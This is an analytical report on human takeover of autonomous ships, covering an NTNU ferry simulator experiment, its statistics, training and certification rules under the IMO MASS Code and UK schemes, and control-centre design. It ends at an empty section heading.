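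Sixteen participants held Norwegian navigation licences, eleven of them for ships of any size. The other sixteen regularly played video games. After some training, each participant watched the ferry cross back and forth by itself until a 7-metre boat came within 40 metres. The ferry stopped to let the boat pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The automation didn't deal with the second boat, so the participant had to press a button to take over and steer clear with a joystick.

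Cheng and colleagues varied five factors, each with two levels:

- Experience: navigator or gamer.
- Boredom: 5 or 30 minutes of watching before the dangerous encounter.
- Task complexity: one ferry and fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries and fifteen other boats.
- Available time: 20 or 60 seconds.
- Warning: the system either asked the participant to take over or stayed silent.

Five factors with two levels each have 32 possible combinations, enough for one participant per combination.

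The data came from a wider NTNU experiment, described in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), in which each participant faced two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, which matches the scenario with the two boats, the participant had to detect the problem. After the first emergency, participants may have been expecting another. An operator on a quiet night watch would have less reason to expect trouble, so the results may be optimistic.

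### How the trials became a network

Cheng and colleagues measured five aspects of each participant's performance. For each one, they used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test which factors made a difference. ANOVA compares the difference between two conditions with the ordinary variation between participants. The researchers drew an arrow in the network if the p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a factor with no effect would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than 1 in 20 experiments.

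| Measure | Source | Factors with an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger in advance | Interview | None |
| Takeover time | Time from the second boat setting off to the switch to manual control | Task complexity, available time, warning |
| Takeover quality | Distance to both boats at the takeover | Boredom, available time |
| Having a strategy for avoiding a collision | Interview | Boredom, available time, warning |
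| Situation during manual steering | Shortest distance to each boat after the takeover | Boredom, available time |

The p-values for takeover time were below 0.0001 for available time, 0.007 for the warning and 0.035 for task complexity. Boredom has three arrows, even though Cheng and colleagues conclude that it mattered only in combination with available time.

If none of the factors had any effect, 25 tests would produce about one arrow by chance. The experiment produced ten, so most of them probably reflect real effects. The missing arrows are harder to interpret, because a factor without an arrow has no effect in the network, even though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. No arrow leads to noticing the danger, which is particularly odd because a warning should help people notice it. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is due to the interviews, in which participants had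 to report afterwards what they had noticed.

The researchers then filled in the conditional probability tables by counting outcomes. For example, if three of the four participants in one combination of conditions took over in time, the table entry is 0.75.

### Who took over in time

With 60 seconds available, everyone took over in time, whether they had one ferry or three and with or without a warning. With 20 seconds, the results were:

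- One ferry with a warning: everyone took over in time.
- One ferry without a warning: three-quarters did.
- Three ferries with a warning: three-quarters did.
- Three ferries without a warning: nobody did.

If the 32 participants were spread evenly, each of these groups had four people. In that case, six of the 16 participants who had 20 seconds were late, including all four in the last group.

Task complexity and the warning therefore affected whether takeovers were late only when time was short. Participants with three ferries may also have been slower when they had 60 seconds, but they had enough spare time to avoid being late. A harder situation might have used up that spare time.

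The combination of three ferries and no warning also looks worse than the two separate effects would suggest. With either problem alone, three-quarters of participants were in time. If these effects multiplied, about 56 per cent of participants facing both problems would still be in time, and the chance that all four would be late would be below 4 per cent. This is some evidence that the factors make each other worse, but each three-quarters figure is also based on only four people.

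Cheng and colleagues report a takeover failure probability of 0.31 in the complex condition. This is the average of 0.625 when the operator has 20 seconds and zero when the operator has 60, because the network gives the two times equal weight. They were equally common in the experiment by design, but a real canal could be very different. If only a tenth of hazards left the operator 20 seconds and the rest left 60, the same two probabilities would give an overall failure probability of 0.06.

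### In time but too close

A participant could take over before the collision and still have little room to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if it was in time and both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres. In the network, the probability of an adequate takeover is 0.69 with 60 seconds and 0.20 with 20 seconds.

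At 5 knots, the second boat covers 15 metres in about 6 seconds. Participants with 20 seconds therefore had about 14 seconds to take over adequately, while the others had about 54. Even so, the 0.69 implies that 5 of the 16 participants with 60 seconds took over when at least one boat was already too close.

The network calculates the 0.20 by multiplying the share of participants who took over in time, 0.625, by the share whose distance was adequate, 0.3125, rather than by counting participants directly. If the second share means 5 of all 16 participants, the multiplication counts late takeovers twice, because someone who takes over after a collision is unlikely to have been at a safe distance. All five would have been among those who took over in time, so the probability of an adequate takeover would be 0.31, which is still less than half the figure for 60 seconds.

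Three more sessions ended in a collision even though the participant had taken over in time and begun steering. The network's probabilities for this stage are 0.12 for adequate performance, 0.75 for inadequate and 0.13 for failure. The inadequate category includes participants who avoided a collision but passed within 15 metres of a boat or reported no strategy, so 0.75 is not an accident rate.

### What four people can show

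Zero successes in four trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 60 per cent. At that rate, all four operators would be late in about 1 of 40 such groups. Likewise, four successes in four trials is compatible with a true rate as low as 40 per cent. The best and worst groups in the takeover table could therefore have the same true rate, though this isn't the most likely explanation.

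Combining the groups gives firmer results. Ten of the 16 participants who had 20 seconds were in time, as were all 16 who had 60 seconds. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.02 for this difference. Among those with 20 seconds, seven of the eight who received a warning were in time, compared with three of the eight who did not (p = 0.12). Comparing one ferry with three gives the same counts and p-value.

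The ANOVA gave smaller p-values, perhaps because it used the takeover times in seconds, which contain more information than a count of late takeovers. The counts alone show that available time matters, but leave more doubt about whether task complexity and the warning do. They also don't show that 60 seconds is safe, because even if all 16 participants took over in time, the true rate of late takeovers could be as high as about 20 per cent.

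### Six late takeovers or ten?

Cheng and colleagues exclude ten sessions from their analysis of manual steering because the collision happened before the takeover. They also define a late takeover as one that happens after the collision, so the takeover table should contain ten late takeovers, but with four participants in each group, it contains six.

For manual steering, the results among participants with 60 seconds are multiples of one eighth for those who had watched for 5 minutes and one sixth for those who had watched for 30 minutes. This fits 14 sessions instead of 16, so two of the ten excluded sessions were probably in the 60-second condition, although the takeover table shows no late takeovers there. The other eight would have been in the 20-second condition, two more than the takeover table implies.

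Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the deadline didn't allow for the length of the boats. The researchers set the second boat's starting distance by multiplying its speed by the available time, but the hulls might have touched a few seconds before that time ran out. A participant who took over in those last seconds would have met the deadline but still collided.

If ten takeovers were late, the share rises from 19 to 31 per cent, and the experiment's clearest result, that 60 seconds was enough for everyone, no longer holds. Available time would still matter, with eight late takeovers when participants had less time and two when they had 60 seconds. Veitch (2023) has published the dataset for the wider experiment, including the raw simulator data, so other researchers can recount the late takeovers.

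### Why navigators did no better than gamers

The ANOVA found no significant effect of experience on any of the five measures. The p-value for takeover time was 0.99, so the two groups' average takeover times were almost identical in this sample. This p-value is not the probability that experience makes no difference.

An experiment of this size could easily miss a useful difference. If the true rate of late takeovers were 10 per cent for navigators and 30 per cent for gamers, an experiment with 16 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six.

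The experiment also compared gamers, who are used to joysticks and simulated worlds, with navigators, who know how vessels move and how other crews behave. These advantages may have offset each other. A third group with neither background would have shown whether both kinds of experience help or neither does. Cheng and colleagues recommend studying knowledge of navigation, steering skill, and familiarity with interfaces and automation separately.

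The task may not have given the navigators much chance to use what they knew. A navigator licensed for large ships had to move an 8-metre ferry out of the way of one boat, without having to negotiate by radio or plan around the weather. The result provides little evidence about situations where the operator has to work out what another ship's crew intends to do.

In a preprint on the wider experiment, with the same title as the journal article, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, in favour of the gamers. In the journal article, Veitch and colleagues instead conclude that both groups had transferable skills but neither did better than the other. With so few participants in each combination, the gamers' advantage could easily depend on the choice of analysis, so the more cautious conclusion is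 better.

### Waiting time as a stand-in for boredom

Cheng and colleagues define boredom as an unpleasant, temporary lack of interest in an activity. As a stand-in for boredom, they varied how long participants watched the ferry. They chose 5 and 30 minutes because earlier research suggested that people stay vigilant for about 5 minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. Veitch and colleagues found that the waiting time affected boredom, which made it a reasonable stand-in, but had only minor effects on performance.

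Waiting also gives participants time to learn how the ferry behaves and how the boats move around it. A participant who has watched for half an hour could therefore find the takeover easier, even if bored.

The steering figures are weak evidence of such an effect. Counts calculated from them suggest that, among participants given 20 seconds, six of the eight who had watched for 5 minutes appear to have had a collision before taking over, compared with two of the eight who had watched for 30 minutes. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but it is the opposite of what one would expect if boredom slowed people down. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert, partly because this seems to help drivers of automated cars. The late takeovers in their own experiment provide little support for the idea.

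Thirty minutes is also short compared with a night watch. The participants knew that researchers were observing them, and the set-up was new to them. An operator in the fifth hour of an ordinary shift has neither of these reasons to stay alert, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect of boredom at work.

### From the canal to a cargo ship

The second boat travelled about 150 metres in 60 seconds. A small ferry can move out of its way in that time, but a large cargo ship may need several minutes to turn or stop. Cheng and colleagues note that other vessels and waterways would need different levels of available time, so neither 20 nor 60 seconds is a sensible standard for remote operators in general. The finding that too little time makes other problems worse could well apply to larger ships, though.

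In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters about a different kind of takeover, in which a junior officer calls the master to the bridge. The master then has to understand and take control of a situation they have not been following. The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and be ready to decide in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. In the most stressful cases they could recall, they had about 8 minutes in total.

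The masters estimated these figures from memory and included the walk to the bridge. A remote operator would usually be at the controls already, as the participants in the ferry experiment were. But the masters had to understand situations that develop on the scale of a cargo ship, which the ferry experiment, held on a canal, didn't test. Their estimates showed no correlation with how long they had served (r = −0.007). The ferry experiment had a similar result for experience, although here everyone was a qualified master.

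The survey results on warnings are less encouraging. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms. In the ferry experiment, the warning concerned a real and imminent danger, and the researchers made sure that participants could see and hear the warning. Operators who have sat through many false or vague alarms may respond more slowly. Veitch and colleagues also call this factor a "decision support system", so its benefit may depend on what the system displayed as well as on the alert itself. Veitch tested and refined the lab's interface for a doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels*, and another interface could give different results.

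Drivers usually respond much faster than either group. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on automated cars, found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers tended to be faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were busy with something else, especially a mentally demanding task. The slower responses of busy drivers fit the late takeovers among participants with three ferries. The drivers' times don't apply to the ferry experiment, because a driver sits facing the road, while the ferry participants had to find the danger on a screen and were timed from when the second boat set off.

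### Has anyone repeated it?

Veitch and colleagues report that performance fell when participants had three vessels, little time or no decision support. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both teams analysed the same 32 people.

Later work has moved towards real vessels but has not repeated the experiment. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a trial in which five participants overrode milliAmpere1, an earlier research vessel, in a harbour basin. They monitored it from a prototype control centre and took control if necessary after the system detected an anomaly. The researchers interviewed them about situation awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. Such a trial can reveal problems that don't appear in a simulator, but five participants are too few to estimate a useful error rate.

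UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a project that also combines simulator experiments with a Bayesian network to study warnings and the complexity of the surroundings. The project shows that researchers who study driving find the method useful too, but it can't confirm the probabilities for ferries.

No one seems to have directly repeated the ferry experiment with new participants yet. A repeat would need to be much larger. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a late-takeover rate of 25 per cent from one of 50 per cent, researchers would need nearly 60 people in each of the two conditions, compared with four per condition in the takeover table.

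## What the models imply for training and competence

In the ferry network, takeover time depends on the available time, the warning and the complexity of the task. Training can't change any of these, only how well an operator copes with them, so getting from a model's result to a training requirement takes several steps.

### From a late takeover to a drill

When the automation misses a hazard and no alarm sounds, the operator may take over too late, as did most of the participants in the ferry experiment who had 20 seconds and no warning. The next step is to list the conditions that delay a takeover and ask what training could do about each.

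| Condition | What training can change | What training can't change |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | How often the operator checks each ship | Whether an alarm sounds |
| Several ships | When the operator asks for help | How many ships there are |
| Little available time | How long the operator needs | How early the hazard appears |
| Unclear picture | How well the operator recognises a small boat on it | The camera and data link |
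| Fatigue | Whether the operator recognises and reports it | The hour and length of the watch |

Suppose an operator is watching three cargo ships when a boat appears, leaving 180 seconds to take over. In simulator trials, operators take an average of 150 seconds: 70 to notice the boat, 50 to judge its course, 20 to choose a manoeuvre and 10 to take control. Practising with the takeover button could save at most 10 seconds, so training should concentrate on noticing and judging. If it cuts these to 50 and 40 seconds, the average falls to 120 seconds. Assuming takeover times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, late takeovers fall from 16 in 100 to 2 in 100.

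The drill could be a two-hour simulated watch over three ships, during which a boat that the automation hasn't detected approaches one of them. To pass, the operator has to:

- take control at least 30 seconds before the deadline
- make a turn that the collision regulations allow and keep a set distance from the boat
- stay in control until the boat is clear

Some training watches should contain no emergency, so that operators don't learn to expect one. The instructor should also count unnecessary takeovers, because otherwise an operator could pass by taking control whenever another vessel appears.

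Passing a single drill is weak evidence of competence, because an operator who is late in a quarter of encounters like the one simulated would still pass three times out of four. Such an operator's chance of passing every drill would fall below 5 per cent only after 11 drills. Recording how many seconds the operator had to spare would give more information from fewer drills.

The models give little guidance on how much improvement to expect from training. In SPAR-H, raising an operator's experience and training from "low" to "high" cuts diagnosis errors by a factor of 20, but that figure doesn't come from remote operators. The ferry experiment didn't compare trained operators with untrained ones. To measure the improvement, a training centre would have to test operators before and after its course and compare them with a group that hadn't taken it yet.

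### When the deadline is too short

If the same operators have only 60 seconds, the training still saves them 30 seconds on average, but it only reduces the share who are late from nearly all to 98 in 100. More practice might help a little, up to a limit. If the picture arrives 5 seconds late, the screens take 10 seconds to switch to a full view, and even a fast operator needs 15 seconds to see which way the boat is moving, nobody can make a sensible takeover in 20 seconds.

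A company can find out whether a scenario is too hard for any operator by giving it to its best operators when they are rested and know what is coming. If they fail, the company has to change the ship, the warning or the way the ship operates. More drills would not solve the problem, and they would give the company grounds to blame operators for failing at an impossible task.

### Regaining situation awareness quickly

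After hours of monitoring, an operator may have only a minute or two to work out where everything is. A fixed order of checks might help, such as the ship's own course and speed, then the nearest vessels, then the room to turn. An instructor can test the operator's understanding by pausing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking where the other vessels are and what they will do next.

Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether such training helps remote operators. The closest evidence comes from automated cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Sportillo and colleagues (2018) used a manual, a virtual-reality headset or a simulator to teach 60 people to use an automated car, and found that the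 type of training affected their later takeovers. Practice probably helps remote operators too, although they have more to work out than drivers do.

### Judging when automation is outside its limits

Operators need to know what the automation is likely to miss, such as a wooden boat in fog. Letting them experience these failures may work better than describing them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though some still didn't check enough.

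Nobody seems to have repeated this with remote operators. A training course with too many failures could also lead operators to distrust automation that usually works, which is another reason to count unnecessary takeovers.

### Switching between ships

An operator who switches from controlling one ship to another may send a command to the wrong ship or expect a heavy ship to turn like a light one. A drill could interrupt a manoeuvre on one ship with an alarm from another and require the operator to name the ship and its heading before giving any command. Operators should also practise handing a ship to another crew before they are overloaded.

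People can learn to manage their attention better, according to a 1994 study by Gopher, Weil and Bareket. Israeli flight cadets who had spent ten hours playing a computer game designed to teach this did better in later test flights than similar cadets who hadn't. But each cadet flew one aircraft, and there seems to be no evidence that training reduces errors when operators switch between ships.

### Handling lost communication

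When the data link fails completely, the operator can neither see nor steer the ship. Training can still prepare the operator to predict what the ship will do by itself, warn traffic services and nearby vessels, and check the situation before taking control again. Drills should also include partial failures, such as a frozen picture, which may be more dangerous than a blank one because the operator may believe it is current.

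No published experiment seems to show that these drills improve remote operators' performance. The case for them is still good, because an operator who doesn't know how the ship behaves without a link has no time to find out during a failure.

### Keeping skills that operators rarely use

The evidence that unused skills decline is much stronger. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles and found that after more than a year without practice, performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower on average. Skills that depended on thinking declined more than physical ones.

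Casner and colleagues (2014) saw a similar difference when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If remote operators are similar, a refresher course that only has them steer with a joystick would train the skill they are least likely to lose.

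### Do remote operators need sea experience?

The STCW Convention, a 1978 treaty, sets the international standards for seafarers' training. An officer needs time at sea to qualify under it, and maritime authorities disagree about whether someone who will only work ashore needs the same experience.

Supporters of a sea-time requirement argue that people learn judgement by living with the consequences of their decisions on a ship. An operator who has felt a ship roll in a turn better understands what a number on a screen means. Someone who has stood watches at night may also be better at guessing what the crew of a fishing boat will do.

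Opponents of requiring sea time can reply that it teaches many tasks a remote operator never performs, and little about working with delayed images or supervising three ships at once. The requirement also limits who can apply. Krogness cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026, and quotes a researcher who says a wheelchair user might be unable to work on a ship but could do the job ashore. If more ships sail without crews, trainees will also have fewer places to gain sea time.

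Neither side has much evidence. The ferry experiment, in which navigators did no better than gamers, was too small to settle the question.

IMO's member states are having a related debate about whether simulator training can replace part of the sea time that officers on conventional ships need for a first certificate. The United States, Japan, Israel, and Brazil with several co-sponsors proposed allowing this. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) records the arguments that simulators can expose trainees to more types of ship and more emergencies, and that experience at sea has a unique value for developing judgement and leadership. India objected that there wasn't enough evidence to replace any of the required 12 months.

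In March, a working group provisionally agreed to allow a replacement of up to three months, with support from more than 37 flag states, according to The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026). This compromise on the number of months doesn't address what people learn in them. For remote operators, a more useful test would compare trained people with and without sea time on simulated watches that include crewed ships behaving unpredictably. If the group without sea time did worse only when encountering those ships, a course could concentrate on such encounters.

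### What the MASS Code says

IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. The Code isn't mandatory. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. IMO also invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to ships under 500 gross tonnage, which include many of today's uncrewed vessels.

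Chapter 14 covers manning, training and watchkeeping. Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those that STCW requires, and should also:

- show that they can perform the tasks they are responsible for
- complete extra training in remote operations and in the systems of the ship and the control centre
- become familiar with each ship they are assigned to, including its emergency procedures
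- take part in the drills required for that ship

If there are seafarers aboard, they should practise emergencies and system failures together with the remote operators.

The Code allows remote operators to keep watch from shore, alone or with officers aboard, provided everyone's authority is clear. It also says that watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive.

The master is responsible for the ship at all times, even when it steers itself. The master may work from the remote operations centre if nobody is aboard, but should otherwise be on the ship. A ship may have several masters during one voyage, but only one at a time. Each needs enough time to build situation awareness before taking command, as do remote operators starting a watch. These rules suit a planned handover, but they can't guarantee enough time when an alarm sounds and the operator has to take over at once.

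### Why national administrations decide so much

Chapter 14 sets no minimum number of drills, no time limit for a takeover and no pass mark. One of its paragraphs says national administrations "may" consider STCW standards for remote operators, while others say operators should be qualified to at least that level. IMO reports that the working group discussed "may" and kept it. One country could therefore require a seagoing certificate while another accepted a shore-based course it considered equivalent, and both could claim to follow the Code.

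This is partly because STCW applies to seafarers serving on board ships. To address this, the Code lets an administration treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room. IMO also chose to set goals rather than detailed rules, because the ships and their technology vary so much. In 2025, its training sub-committee noted that detailed training requirements would have to wait until the Code's technical requirements were final, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* (2025).

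The review of STCW is still in early drafting. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* lists more than 400 gaps in the current rules and gives 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for the committee to consider a revised treaty. Work began with the chapters on deck and engine officers. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* (2026) lists digital skills and simulator training among the open questions, but not a certificate for remote operators.

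IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory MASS Code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Before the Code becomes mandatory, an "experience-building phase" is supposed to show how well the voluntary Code works. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) gives 2030 as the expected end of this phase.

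In May, the working group ran out of time to plan the phase. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), and a new working group is due to draft the plan and a form for reporting experience. Some delegations want the phase to examine what skills masters and remote operators need. To help with that, the form should record whether there was a warning before each takeover, how much time the operator had and needed, and when the operator had last practised.

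### Existing competence schemes

The United Kingdom already has a detailed pilot scheme for operators of uncrewed vessels less than 24 metres long and under 500 gross tonnage. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* describes the scheme as voluntary. The UK has sided with those who think remote operators need sea experience. Under the agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025), operators must already hold a certificate for workboats, merchant ships or fishing vessels. That certificate also determines which vessels they may operate remotely, and where.

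The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets out three stages. A first course of at least 40 hours qualifies candidates to keep a watch. They then work at least 120 hours over 15 days in a remote operations centre, and a second course of at least 40 hours qualifies them for management. They also need training specific to the company, control centre and vessel. Eleven two-hour takeover drills would take up more than half of the first course's 40-hour minimum, so an instructor who wanted a reliable pass mark would probably need a longer course or shorter drills.

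A British certificate may not be enough outside UK waters. *MGN 703*, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's current guidance for certain remotely operated workboats, tells owners who operate there to check local qualification requirements with the coastal state.

*Competences for MASS ROC Operators*, a study from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), describes the tasks in a future control centre, including voyage planning, navigation, engineering and emergencies, and the information and resources each one requires. It then uses these descriptions to identify the competences operators will need. This resembles the first steps of deriving a drill from an error model. But a list of tasks doesn't show which conditions make an operator fail, so instructors still need the risk-influencing factors to decide how hard to make the drill.

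The classification society DNV published a competence standard for operators of remote control centres in 2021, with a recommended practice for certifying those operators. Two Russian maritime universities run training programmes for autonomous ships, according to IMO's training sub-committee.

In the UK, remote work can count towards keeping a seagoing certificate. The MASS Code also allows this if the national administration agrees. An officer could therefore spend years ashore and still renew a certificate that was based on sea experience.

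To keep the separate British certificate for remote operators, an operator must work at least 400 hours over 50 days within five years and take a refresher course. That is an average of ten eight-hour watches a year. If operators have to take over once in every 200 hours, one who works the minimum would do so only twice in five years. Such an operator would stay familiar with monitoring but would have to practise takeovers in a simulator. A course every five years is probably too infrequent for this, because skills can decline substantially within a year.

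## What the models imply for control centres, ships and staffing

If even the best-trained operators can't take over before a deadline, the designers have to give them more time. The available time depends on how far away the ship detects a hazard, how fast the two approach each other and how long the ship takes to get clear. Designers can influence all three, as well as how quickly an operator understands the situation.

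### How far ahead a ship has to detect a boat

An analyst can estimate the shortest safe detection range with one formula:

range = closing speed × (response time + manoeuvring time)

Response time runs from the first detection to the operator's first command, and manoeuvring time from that command until the ship is clear.

*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), which DNV consultants wrote for EMSA, describes a hypothetical fleet of three identical uncrewed cargo ships sailing between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark. Each is 80 metres long and travels at 10 knots. As a worked case, suppose one of them meets a fishing boat almost head-on, also travelling at 10 knots. Their closing speed is about 20 knots, or 10.3 metres per second.

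The times in this example are assumptions. The automation detects the boat and spends 60 seconds looking for a way round before it sounds an alarm. Operators then need 90 seconds on average to give their first command, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. A designer who used the average would leave about half of them too late, so the calculation uses 150 seconds, which only about 2 in 100 exceed. The ship needs another 120 seconds to turn clear:

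10.3 × (60 + 150 + 120) = 3,400 metres

The sensors therefore have to detect the boat at 3.4 kilometres in any weather the ship sails in. If they detect it only at 2 kilometres, the collision is 194 seconds away. The automation uses 60 of those seconds and the manoeuvre needs 120, so the operator has 14 seconds left. A real calculation would also include a margin for passing at a safe distance and the change in closing speed as the ship turns.

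Small boats are the hardest to detect. Øie and colleagues warn that radar, laser sensors and AIS may all miss leisure craft. In high seas, the radar might pick up a weak echo and then lose it, leaving the operator to search a large area by camera. They recommend several independent types of detection system, at least two of which can each give the operator a good enough picture on their own. However, fog can degrade a camera and a laser sensor at the same time.

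### Three ways to gain time

The table shows how much each change would reduce the required range in the same encounter.

| Change | Time needed | Closing speed | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 seconds | 20 knots | 3.4 km |
| The alarm sounds at first detection | 270 seconds | 20 knots | 2.8 km |
| The ship sails at 6 knots | 330 seconds | 16 knots | 2.7 km |
| The ship acts by itself if nobody responds within 60 seconds of the alarm | 240 seconds | 20 knots | 2.5 km |
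| All three | 180 seconds | 16 knots | 1.5 km |

Sailing slowly is the simplest change, but the 50-mile crossing would take more than eight hours instead of five, so a company would probably slow down only in fog or heavy traffic. Many ships also turn less well at low speed. If the manoeuvring time rose from 120 to 180 seconds, the required range would be 3.2 kilometres and most of the benefit of slowing down would be lost.

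The last-resort action is the hardest to design. Øie and colleagues use the term "minimum risk condition" for the safest state a ship can enter when it can't continue normally, such as stopping or holding position. They advise designers not to make the last of these states depend on the operator alone. Stopping roughly halves the closing speed, which gives the operator more time, but it leaves the ship in the fishing boat's path. In the ferry experiment, the automation stopped for one boat and left the ferry in the path of another. Automation that has just failed to find a way round may have no better option than stopping, so the 2.5 kilometres in the table applies only if the ship can get clear by itself.

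Øie and colleagues also suggest that a critical event on one ship could put the whole fleet into a minimum risk condition, and that the control centre could have an emergency stop button for all the ships. This would free the operator to deal with one emergency, but in the busy Kattegat it might leave two other ships motionless in the way of traffic.

Handing control to the operator doesn't in itself make the ship safe, because an operator who takes over when the sensors have failed may have to steer with the same poor data. In *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026) tested a system that gives the operator more authority as the sensor data become less reliable. In 40 runs with 16 deliberate sensor disturbances, the software took about 3 seconds on average to detect a fault, far less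 than the 150 seconds allowed for the operator above. The researchers didn't measure workload.

### Which events deserve an alarm?

An earlier alarm gives the operator more time to respond to each event but may also produce more alarms. Suppose one operator supervises three ships that meet 60 vessels during a watch, and only one encounter requires the operator to intervene. An alarm that sounds at the first sign of a conflict goes off 20 times, while one that first gives the automation 60 seconds to find a solution goes off 4 times. If each alarm takes the operator 90 seconds to handle, the early alarms take up 30 minutes of the watch instead of 6, and 19 of the 20 are unnecessary. Operators who learn to expect false alarms may respond more slowly and lose the 60 seconds gained by the earlier alarm.

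A designer can avoid part of this problem with two levels of alert. A quiet notification could appear at first detection, then an alarm if the automation still has no solution a minute later. Øie and colleagues recommend alert levels with explicit criteria for when the operator must step in. In their imagined control centre, only the most critical alarms appear on the main screen. The ranking of alerts would have to change as time runs out, because a minor alert on one ship can become urgent while the operator is busy with another.

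None of this helps with silent failures, which the automation doesn't detect and which Øie and colleagues treat as a major concern. One of their measures is to have each detection system compare its results with the others. If the camera software reports a boat and the radar doesn't, the disagreement can trigger an alert. This catches some silent failures, but not those in which no sensor detects the boat.

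### Showing what the automation has detected and intends

The operator largely relies on the same data as the automation. To identify a boat that the software can't classify, the operator needs information that only a person can interpret, such as an unprocessed camera image. Øie and colleagues also want the software to give a confidence score for each object and to announce key decisions before the ship acts on them. An operator who sees "timber, 55 per cent" beside an object has a reason to check the image and may recognise a kayak.

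Researchers have proposed many more displays than they have tested. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* covers 100 studies, and the evidence behind its examples varies widely:

| Idea | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken prompts for novice navigators | Simulator experiments | Situation awareness and decisions improved |
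| A camera with a narrow view, added to radar data | Bridge simulator | The operator manoeuvred more cautiously but wanted a full view |
| Cameras with a 360-degree view | Survey of 32 people | 11 wanted them |
| Panels on the hull that show other vessels what the ship intends | 3D simulation only | No evidence from real encounters |
| A standard display with coloured alerts and a few options for intervening | Prototype and expert walkthrough | No measured effect on takeovers |

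The survey answers are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't show that a wider view prevents collisions.

The review also finds that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust. That may be better for safety, because an operator who learns that the software often misses wooden boats should trust it less near a fishing harbour.

*Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight empirical studies. In one of them, Madsen and colleagues showed nautical students and licensed navigators the reasoning behind an automated system's collision avoidance. The added layers of information improved participants' situation awareness, especially their ability to predict what would happen next, but too much information sometimes made them passive. The review also reports that such layers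 don't improve situation awareness consistently.

Extra information can raise workload because it takes time to read. Suppose each of three ships announces 20 decisions an hour and the operator needs 10 seconds to check each one. Checking them takes 10 minutes of every hour, during which the operator isn't looking for boats that the software has missed. During a takeover, an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read is worthwhile only if it saves more than 20 seconds of working out what is happening or prevents a bad decision. Designers should therefore measure how quickly operators reach a correct decision, and also ask whether they like the display.

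The larger review proposes a system that would adjust the amount of explanation to suit the operator's workload and the risk. This is sensible, but the system would have to detect when the operator is overloaded, and the heart and skin sensors in the Tetris experiment barely did this.

### Helping the operator switch ships

An operator who switches to a ship that has been steering itself has no officer on watch to ask what has happened, unlike a ship's master who comes to the bridge in an emergency. Øie and colleagues suggest that a playback function or a log could provide this information. Played at ten times normal speed, the last five minutes would take 30 seconds to watch. That could be worthwhile when another vessel has behaved oddly, but not when the operator has only 14 seconds.

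Their other measures address commands to the wrong ship and mistakes about what has failed. The screens should show which ship the operator is controlling, whether its data are delayed, and whether the automation has failed to detect something, analyse the situation or act. A large display should keep the rest of the fleet visible while the operator works on one ship.

A control centre needs more than a copy of a ship's bridge to achieve all this. Saghafian and colleagues describe an experiment by Man and colleagues in which people ashore monitored six cargo ships with ordinary radar, electronic charts and cameras. Without adaptation for work ashore, these tools reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and made participants more likely to accept the automation's output. Øie and colleagues' imagined control centre starts with equipment equivalent to a ship's, so the additional displays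 would be essential.

### How many ships, and how many people?

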